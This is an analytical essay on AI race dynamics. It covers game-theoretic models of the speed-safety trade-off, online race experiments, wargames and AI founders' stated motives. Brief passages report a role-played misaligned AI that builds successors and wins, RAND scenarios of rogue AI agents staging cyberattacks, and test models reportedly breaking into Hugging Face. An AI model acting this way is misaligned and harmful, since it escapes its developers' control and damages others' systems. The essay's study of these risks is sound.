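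Most of these examples are weak guides to AI because no country expected its rival's vaccines or clones to defeat it in a war. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, and several countries built them, though far fewer than could have. Grace is more persuasive when she argues that economic pressure is finite. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If people neglected such a useful discovery for eleven years, they could presumably choose to delay a dangerous one for a while.

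Inevitability is also a poor argument for haste, because an event that is certain to happen could still be delayed by ten years. That delay matters a great deal if researchers need those years to learn how to control the machine.

### When the same forecast favours caution

A government that believes takeoff will be fast should slow down if it thinks it would probably lose control. In the example with a 20% chance of a Chinese project, the United States should hold back once its own chance of losing control exceeds 20%, even if it cares about nobody else. A faster takeoff makes a lead more valuable, but it also makes the leader more likely to lose control because there is less time to test each version.

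Caution also makes more sense when a rival would suffer from an accident too. A Chinese government that believes an uncontrolled AI would destroy China has its own reason to wait, whatever it thinks of the United States. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that this kind of self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But the rival has to believe in the danger. If only one side takes it seriously, that side may conclude that it has to win because the other is careless.

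Agreements are easier to keep when each side can check the other. Katzke and Futerman cite arms control research suggesting that inspections often fail because they reveal military secrets. Inspections work best for technologies that have easily distinguished military and civilian forms and that neither side has built into the rest of its economy. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence qualifies, because it would need huge, visible data centres and nobody would yet depend on it.

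That looks less convincing now. The companies closest to superintelligence are developing it as the next version of products that more than a billion people use, and an inspector can't tell from the size of a data centre which model it is training. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is much harder to count than missiles. But imperfect inspections can still be enough, because in a trust dilemma neither side wants to cheat unless it fears that the other is cheating. The inspections only have to keep that fear low enough.

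A country that can't check on its rival could threaten it instead. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power sabotages any project that comes close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time, but they aren't sure it is wise. Better algorithms would eventually let a project run without large data centres to attack. And if projects became too secure to hack, missiles would be the only threat left.

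### How expecting a race can start one

In a true prisoner's dilemma, a country races no matter what it expects its rival to do, but in a trust dilemma its choice depends on that expectation. Suppose two governments have the payoffs in the last column of the table above, and each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will hold back. That is more than the 33% they need, so both hold back. Then one of them announces that it intends to win, and nothing else changes. The other now sees only a 30% chance that its rival will hold back, so it starts racing. The first then has to race as well, and each can cite the other's data centres as proof that it was right to race.

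Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the great powers were not yet in such a race. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They worried that American talk of a race would persuade China to join one.

Advocates of speed can add to the danger by describing what they would do if they won. Katzke and Futerman cite an essay in which Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. He meant this as a way to protect democracy, but a Chinese official who reads the essay and believes takeoff will be fast has a good reason to hurry.

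## Models of the race between speed and safety

A country in a trust dilemma either races or holds back, but AI developers can choose how much safety to give up for speed. In this speed-safety trade-off, they take money, computing power or time from making a system safe and spend it on going faster. Economists and philosophers have built models to work out what developers will choose. They solve most of these models for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone.

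### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known of these models. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

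A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. The paper calls e enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − D, which gives it a payoff of just under s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. It therefore overtakes if

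s − D > s(1 − e)

or, rearranged, if s > D/e. The leader chooses D/e (or 1, if D/e is larger than that), the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to overtake.

Suppose the leader's capability advantage, D, is 0.2. If the enmity between the teams, e, is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by dropping its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, but staying behind is worth the same (0.4 × 0.5). If e is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The follower loses in both cases, and the leader cuts its precautions only because the follower might otherwise cut more and win.

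To study more teams, the paper draws each team's skill at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting safety. If nobody knows anyone's skill, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each such win is worth se. But with n teams, the cut also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en). The added risk matters much more with two teams, when each would win half the time without cutting safety, than with five, when each would win a fifth of the time.

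The table shows the chance of disaster by the paper's formulas when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own skill. In that case, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

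Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's skill. Teams that know one another's skill cut their precautions whenever the race is close, as it usually is with many teams. This result depends on the teams choosing their safety level once and being unable to respond to rivals later.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every new team brings its own skill. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's total resources fixed and varies the number of firms sharing them. Each firm divides its part between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes doom less likely but slows the firm down. When there are more firms, a larger fraction of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end badly.

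In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms only when the market is below a critical size. In larger markets that value is negative, but they race anyway. In a summary published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well join and hope to win. This would explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the danger, hurry despite it and ask for rules that bind everyone.

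Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. Extra resources make doom less likely when there are few firms, because each can do more safety work as well as move faster, but more likely when there are many. Limiting access to chips could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms and increase it in one with few. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve matters, as can a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly, because its rivals then slow down too.

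Adding competitors doesn't increase the danger in every model. In one by Polborn (2025), players compete by doing something unsafe that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown limit. Going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. A regulator who wants to merge AI companies for safety needs to know which of these models is closer to the real industry.

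### Deploying at a loss

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, derives a similar temptation from real-options theory, which treats an investment as an option its owner can use now or later. The theory usually favours waiting when the outcome is very uncertain, and Tan wanted to explain why the United States and China are hurrying instead.

Two countries each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V to its owner, and otherwise a catastrophe costs both countries D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

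first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever V is above I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. When V is between these two thresholds, each country deploys early even though it expects to lose by doing so.

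With made-up values of I = 1, π = 0.6 and D = 20, the thresholds are 1.7 and 15. If AGI is worth 10, the first country to deploy expects −3 and the second −8, though both would get 0 if neither deployed. If D doubles to 40, the upper threshold rises to 28 and the lower one stays at 1.7. A revised version of the paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), states the general result that a worse catastrophe widens the range in which countries deploy at a loss.

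A country that considers itself more careful than its rival has an even stronger reason to hurry. Suppose it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5. The lower threshold becomes (1 − 20 × 0.1)/0.6, which is negative, so the country would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from deploying first. For the same reason, Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would stop the race. It would make both sides more afraid of a catastrophe, and a country that fears a careless rival will cause one has a reason to deploy sooner.

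One remedy is to share the prize, but in the example, countries stop deploying at a loss only if the second country gets at least 47% of it. Another remedy is to make the winner liable for the damage. Tan's formula for the necessary liability can't be right, because it gives zero for a race in which the winner takes everything. By Tan's other equations, the liability in such a race would have to be as large as D, and nobody could collect it after an extinction.

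The catastrophe cancels out only because Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first, at the same level of safety. If a country's decision to wait led its rival to wait too, waiting would prevent or postpone the catastrophe, and D would matter a great deal. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of moving first can make firms deploy prematurely, but that firms may also wait too long, each leaving the risky experimenting to a rival.

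### Firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits. The firms can race at top speed, pause, or pace themselves by keeping level with the threshold.

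In a simple example with made-up numbers, the disaster rate is the same at any height above the threshold. Developing at top speed adds 40% a year to a firm's own profits and takes 30% a year from its rival's, and the threshold rises at half of top speed. Each firm's profits then grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace themselves. Racing together adds five percentage points of growth, so both firms prefer pacing if the disaster rate when they race is above 5% a year.

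A firm whose rival will race regardless faces a different choice. By slowing to half speed it gives up 20 points of its own growth, so it slows down only if the disaster rate is above 20% a year. That leaves three cases:

- Below 5% a year, the firms race, and no equilibrium has them pacing together for good.
- Between 5% and 20%, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the firms do whichever each expects of the other.
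- Above 20%, pacing is an equilibrium and endless racing isn't.

The middle case, a trust dilemma, covers a wide range of risks. But pacing is possible only if the firms are still near the threshold. A leader already far above it would have to wait a long time for safety research to catch up, would be in danger the whole time, and may prefer to keep racing. The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is, which nobody does for AI.

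Secrecy makes pacing harder. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's capabilities only when the rival deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lasting lead before its rival notices and starts racing too. With future profits discounted at 20% a year and a disaster rate of 6%, the firms in the example can keep pacing only if the delay is less than about five months. At a disaster rate of 10%, the delay can be a little over two years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by reporting on AI models that a company uses only internally. Their version assumes that an AI model does no damage before deployment, which is optimistic, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

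*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between firms in which stopping is permanent. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The same happens if each firm has too little confidence that its rival is rational. When that confidence is moderate, finding out faster can do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

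These results seem to contradict the finding that racing teams are safest when they know nothing, but the competitors in the two cases can use information differently. A team that chooses its precautions once can use news of a close rival only to take fewer. A firm that can change its speed can also use the news to punish a rival that breaks away, and a rival that expects this has less reason to try. Real companies can change their plans, so the case for openness is probably more relevant to agreements on pacing.

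### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the race a length in months. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Each of three labs spends a constant share x of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Its computing power, K, doubles every six months, and capability grows according to

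dF/dt = φ(F) √(xK)

The factor φ(F) rises tenfold over the takeoff because better AI makes research more productive. The square root means that four times as much computing power only doubles the pace. Integrating from F = 0 to F = 1, and setting the constants so that a 50% share takes 18 months, gives the length of takeoff T in months:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 √(0.5/x)

A lab that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% takes 22 months instead of 18. The delay is small because a slower lab does its later research with more chips.

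The danger at each moment, λ, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) dF/dt] e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of using AI of a given capability, k is the danger of each further step up, and S is safety knowledge. At the baseline effort, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. Going slower therefore lets labs reach each level with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months exposed to the danger at that level. Adding up λ over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

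A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys them all. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

Gan then calculates how much one more month of delay has to reduce the cumulative hazard before it is worth accepting. A common rule that slows all the labs equally doesn't affect who wins, so the only cost is getting the money later, at a discount rate of 0.25% a month. A racing lab is harder to persuade. It counts only a third of the danger from its own research, because the other two labs bear the rest, and this triples the discounting part to 0.75%. It would also lose ground to two rivals, which adds 7.5%:

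3 × 0.25% + 2 × 0.5 × 7.5% = 8.25%

The racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the common rule does.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
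| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Research can continue even at a 0.06% share of computing power, because that power keeps doubling every six months. After 69 months, 0.06% of a lab's computing power is more than its entire stock at the start. If a pacing agreement also limited chips, the same share would take far longer to reach that amount.

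The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that drop depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the drop. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it causes, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for 39% of the drop. The average of the two shares is 65%. The two causes reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger will take more of it for the same prize.

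These inputs are scenario values, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The 18 months is therefore an input to the model, and only the 69 months is a result. When the full-speed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. The common rule also maximizes only the labs' own expected value, leaving out what everyone else would gain from earlier AI or lose in a catastrophe.

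The comparisons between policies are more useful than the dates. If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. This is less encouraging than the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on firms that commit themselves to caution. Raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance only to 54%, partly because the labs respond by racing harder. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

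In theory, complete openness would be as effective as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring the danger closer for itself as much as for the others. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### How an expected date changes the race

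The model in *Racing to the Precipice* does not include time, so a team that learns AGI is two years away instead of twenty has no arrival date to update. The news can affect a race only indirectly, through the size of the prize, the value of a lead, the weight developers give to the future, or the time left for safety work.

People who expect a fast takeoff think the winner will dominate, which raises e and makes the leader less careful. But they also expect a lead of a few months to become a large gap in capability, which raises D and lets the leader be more careful. If both double, from D = 0.2 and e = 0.5 to D = 0.4 and e = 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. The claim that a fast takeoff makes racers reckless therefore depends on the stakes growing faster than the lead.

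All three labs in Gan's model start level, so none has a lead to use for safety, and a month's head start is only something to compete for. If the effect of a head start on the odds of winning is doubled, the labs put 95% of their computing power, the most they can, into capability research. Takeoff then lasts 14.6 months and the chance of catastrophe is 81%. If the effect is halved, they put in 8%, takeoff lasts 29 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. A belief in fast takeoff encourages speed most when the race is close.

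The effect of developers' patience is less clear. Fudenberg and Koh find that patient firms are more willing to pace themselves if the danger grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, because the worst risks of racing come later. A company that expects a rival to make it irrelevant within three years has little reason to be patient. But Gan calculates that discounting the future is a very small part of what drives the labs.

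A near date also leaves less time for safety work. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time before deployment and λ is how fast safety research progresses. If λ is 0.2 a year, the chance is 18% after one year and 63% after five. With the same costs as before, countries that deploy after one year do so at a loss if AGI is worth between 5.5 and 96. If they deploy after five years, the range is 1.6 to 13.

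Gan varies the length of takeoff directly. If a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months, the labs never settle at a 50% research share, however strong the contest. They still race, but more extremely. At the original contest strength, labs raise their research share to the 95% limit when takeoff lasts nine or twelve months. They finish in 7 months with a 77% chance of catastrophe in the nine-month case, and in 9.4 months with a 79% chance in the twelve-month case. With a 36-month takeoff, they choose a 33% share, finish in 39 months and face a 66% chance.

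Labs hurry more in a short takeoff because Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75% whatever the takeoff's length. A short takeoff spreads the same danger over fewer months, so each extra month is riskier. At a 50% research share and an 18-month takeoff, a month's delay removes 10.8 points of cumulative hazard through better safety knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, it removes 11.0 and adds 6.4, so the labs gain much less by waiting. The common rule would still stretch the nine-month takeoff to 63 months, with a 10% chance of catastrophe.

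None of this depends on the year takeoff starts, because Gan's model begins at the Automated Coder with safety knowledge at zero and would run the same way from 2027 or 2047. A later start helps only if researchers use the extra time. If the labs began with one more year of safety research and kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's equations would fall from 75% to 39%. But the lower danger would give each lab less reason to hold back, so they would all race at the 95% limit, and the chance would be 45%.

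## Experiments with people in simulated races

Researchers use race models to work out what developers would do if they always pursued their own interests correctly. A few researchers have instead put people into simulated races to see what they do. The players usually don't run AI companies, and they risk at most a few pounds or an afternoon of their time, but unlike the developers in a model, they can behave in ways the designer didn't expect.

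### Racing for a two-pound prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran the most tightly controlled of these races. Contrary to the two hypotheses they had registered in advance, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how safely people played, and people's attitudes to risk did not predict how they played.

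Each player represented a company and raced against one stranger online. The instructions described a race for "technological supremacy" and didn't mention AI. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 more points whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

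The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. If the maximum risk was 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers ran no risk, and a winner's setback did not reduce anyone else's earnings.

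The table applies these rules to a nine-round race and gives the points a player could expect.

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe all but once | Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |
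| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Against a cautious rival, a single Unsafe move was enough to win, and the maximum risk hardly affected the value of that move, which may partly explain why raising the maximum changed so little. But people took far more risk than a single Unsafe move carried. They chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, so a typical winner had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything at 60% and a one-in-two chance at 90%. Because the sample was small, the experiment could have missed a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction between the two rates of Unsafe choices.

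Fernández Domingos and Han first measured each player's attitude to risk by having them pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to play Unsafe.

After seeing how the first two groups played, Fernández Domingos and Han added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%. These players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, more than either of the other groups, though the differences were only just significant (p = 0.049 for each comparison). (One caption in the paper reverses this result, but the averages are clear.) However, the groups played in different months, and 69% of the new group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk and account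 for paired players' effects on each other.

### Copying, trailing and first moves

Fernández Domingos and Han then used logistic regression to look for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onward. This method estimates how much each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe move. The last column of the table shows the chance of an Unsafe move, calculated from the coefficients in their fullest regression, for a player who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either move.

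| Circumstance | Coefficient | p | Chance of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival just played Unsafe, player just played Safe | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
| Player is one step further ahead, both just played Safe | −0.296 | 0.048 | 43% |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | about 0.06 | 55% |

Copying the rival is the strongest of these patterns. In a simpler version of the regression, its coefficient is 0.832, enough to raise the probability of a player's choice from 50% to 70%.

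The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, although that is the claim in the paper's title. The effect in the table applies when both players have just played Safe, and it is no longer significant (−0.238, p = 0.113) when the regression leaves out the first move. The effect reverses after a player's own Unsafe move. The relevant coefficients then add up to about +0.17 for each step ahead, so players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. This situation was common, because more than half of all moves were Unsafe.

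Players may also have chosen Unsafe because of the scoring rules rather than fear. Losers ran no risk and Unsafe always earned 1.4 points more, so someone too far behind to win should have chosen it every time. Real races differ because a company in last place can still cause an accident.

These findings are weaker evidence than a successful preregistered test would have been. Researchers register hypotheses in advance so that they can't choose them after seeing the data, and anyone who searches a large set of decisions for patterns will find some by chance. The experiment also didn't assign the rival's moves at random. A rival's Unsafe move may have been a response to something the player did earlier, so Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as cause and effect. The regressions leave out the round number, so if both players tended to choose Unsafe more often as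 the likely end approached, they would seem to be copying each other.

The results also depend on the type of regression. The preregistered type gives each pair its own baseline, and its coefficient for copying is only 0.282, just short of significance (p = 0.057). It also shows that people who had just played Unsafe were significantly more likely to switch to Safe, an effect that does not appear in the main regressions.

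To interpret the patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival. When simulated players reliably imitate whoever earns the most, the copying strategy that opens with Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 60%, and the one that opens with Safe dominates at 90%. Real players showed no such shift, and the simulation fits them best when its players behave much more randomly.

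The paper recommends reducing competitive pressure on AI developers. That may be good advice, but the experiment can't show how people would have played with less competition, because everyone in it had a rival and the same prize to win.

### Role-play and tabletop exercises

Role-playing exercises let people negotiate, bluff and threaten, which nobody could do in the online race. *Intelligence Rising*, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, is one of the longest-running. An early account, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), drew on 30 sessions. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the current version, a four- or five-hour game with cards and dice. There are usually four teams, which play governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

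The developers later published lessons from 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. The companies generally raced each other, and they emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the race was very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. He said safety could still be a priority if it counted as part of national security.

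These lessons are the facilitators' own reflections on games they ran over four years. People assigned to rival governments and companies in a game built to simulate a race will probably race. Their behavior is more interesting when their roles don't obviously require it, such as when they promise governments safety and then neglect it. Gruetzemacher also has a view about what players should learn, since he wanted to show the game to members of the Trump administration to help them see the need for coordination.

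The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise, which it offers to other groups on its *About Us* page. Players take the parts of governments, AI companies, safety researchers and the AI itself. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes playing the AI. Adler rolled dice at the start and played a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable, including at training more powerful successors.

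The exercise and the AI Futures Project's forecast have shaped each other. The project's *AI 2027* lists wargames among the things that informed its scenario, and a teaching guide of the same name puts their number at about 25. The scenario then set the pace of AI progress in the session that Adler played. A fast takeoff in such a game is therefore an assumption, and the game can only show how people respond to it.

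Players' responses seem to depend heavily on what the organisers tell them about their roles. One player compared two sessions. In the first, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the competent and worried government was China's. Missiles destroyed data centres at one point, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence than the United States, and could not win support for a treaty even from trading partners such as Brazil. It also had little time, because the session began about nine months before superintelligence.

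Two sessions are only anecdotal evidence, and in each the instructions had already made one side cautious. Superintelligence was near in both games, but only one ended in a pause. What the stronger country believed about the danger mattered at least as much as how soon superintelligence would arrive. The organisers favour caution. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. A group with the opposite view could have chosen different starting conditions and a different chance of misalignment.

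The research organisation RAND runs exercises in which participants act as senior US security officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. Another scenario in the series, Two Moonshots, simulates a race in which China has a crash programme to develop advanced AI and a US company asks the US government for support.

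According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on Two Moonshots, participants had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's timetable were believable. When they discussed what was holding American companies back, they often recommended capital investment. They also wanted the government to understand advanced AI better, at home and abroad. This is some evidence that a rival's timetable can lead officials to favour speed. To test whether the timetable caused this preference, RAND would have to give another group the same scenario with a later date.

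### Changing the date people expect

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but told all their players to expect the same number of rounds. No published experiment seems to have randomly given people different arrival dates for advanced AI and then asked whether its development should speed up or slow down.

The closest study is a survey experiment on jobs by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, whose abstract appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that AI would threaten jobs in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth was given no date. Nearer dates generally didn't increase people's worry about losing jobs, or their support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation.

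Support for limiting automation is the best proxy among these measures for support for slowing AI down, but it is a loose one, because someone may want to protect office jobs and also want their country to reach superintelligence first. The texts warned readers about unemployment and did not describe a rival to beat.

*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. If readers didn't believe the nearer dates, the experiment is weak evidence of how a minister or chief executive who does believe them would react.

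Ordinary surveys show that people can expect AI soon and still want caution. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of Americans in which the median guess was two years for AGI and five for superintelligence, excluding people who answered "never". The survey also found widespread support for slowing down advanced AI. It didn't randomly assign respondents different timelines to consider, so it can't show whether expecting AI soon caused that support. Respondents also guessed five years for "human-level AI", which means nearly the same thing as AGI, so many of them may not have clearly understood what they were predicting.

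Experts may be even harder to influence with a short text. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with training or work experience in machine learning and asked when AGI should be built. Their answers ranged from "as fast as possible" to never, and people at the two extremes held very different technical beliefs. Reading short arguments about AI didn't significantly change participants' views, though the study didn't test texts that gave different arrival dates.

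The expected date could matter more to people playing a game than to people reading about it in a survey. Fernández Domingos and Han could tell half their pairs to expect six rounds and half to expect twenty, with the same prize and the same maximum risk. Players who expect a short race have less time to recover from falling behind, and the researchers could see from the first few moves whether that makes them choose Unsafe sooner.

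## How AI companies have acted on the expectation

The founders of the leading AI companies left records of what they expected and what they did about it, and some of the frankest are emails they didn't write for publication. These records are useful because nobody can run an experiment that gives one company an early date for superintelligence and another a late one.

### Why the founders started

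Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 and ranked AI as the century's greatest risk. He and Hassabis needed an investor who took such dates seriously. According to Cade Metz's history *Genius Makers* (2021), they met one, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Institute's annual summit. Hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI in 2010, so there is little sign that they were trying to beat a careless rival.

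By 2015 the rival to beat was DeepMind, which Google had bought the year before. That May, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with several others in December. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public, along with one from 2017 in which two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, objected to the control Musk wanted. They wrote that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk's plan would let him become the dictator.

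In a January 2016 email that OpenAI released in 2024, Sutskever argued that if takeoff was fast and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI was then a three-week-old non-profit with nothing to sell, so commercial motives don't explain the advice, though they may explain why the company kept following it.

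Dario Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. He told Fortune in 2023 that, while building GPT-2 and GPT-3, the group had come to believe that more computing power would keep making models better but that scale alone would not make them safe. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) suggested that AI could start to rival the industrial revolution within a decade. The company's constitution for its Claude models (2026) describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave it to others.

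In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He calls it a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some recruits choose Anthropic because of it. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence so that it can also run the race to the top. Amodei may be right about his motives, but whatever they are, a competitor that loses customers to a better Claude has the same reason to hurry.

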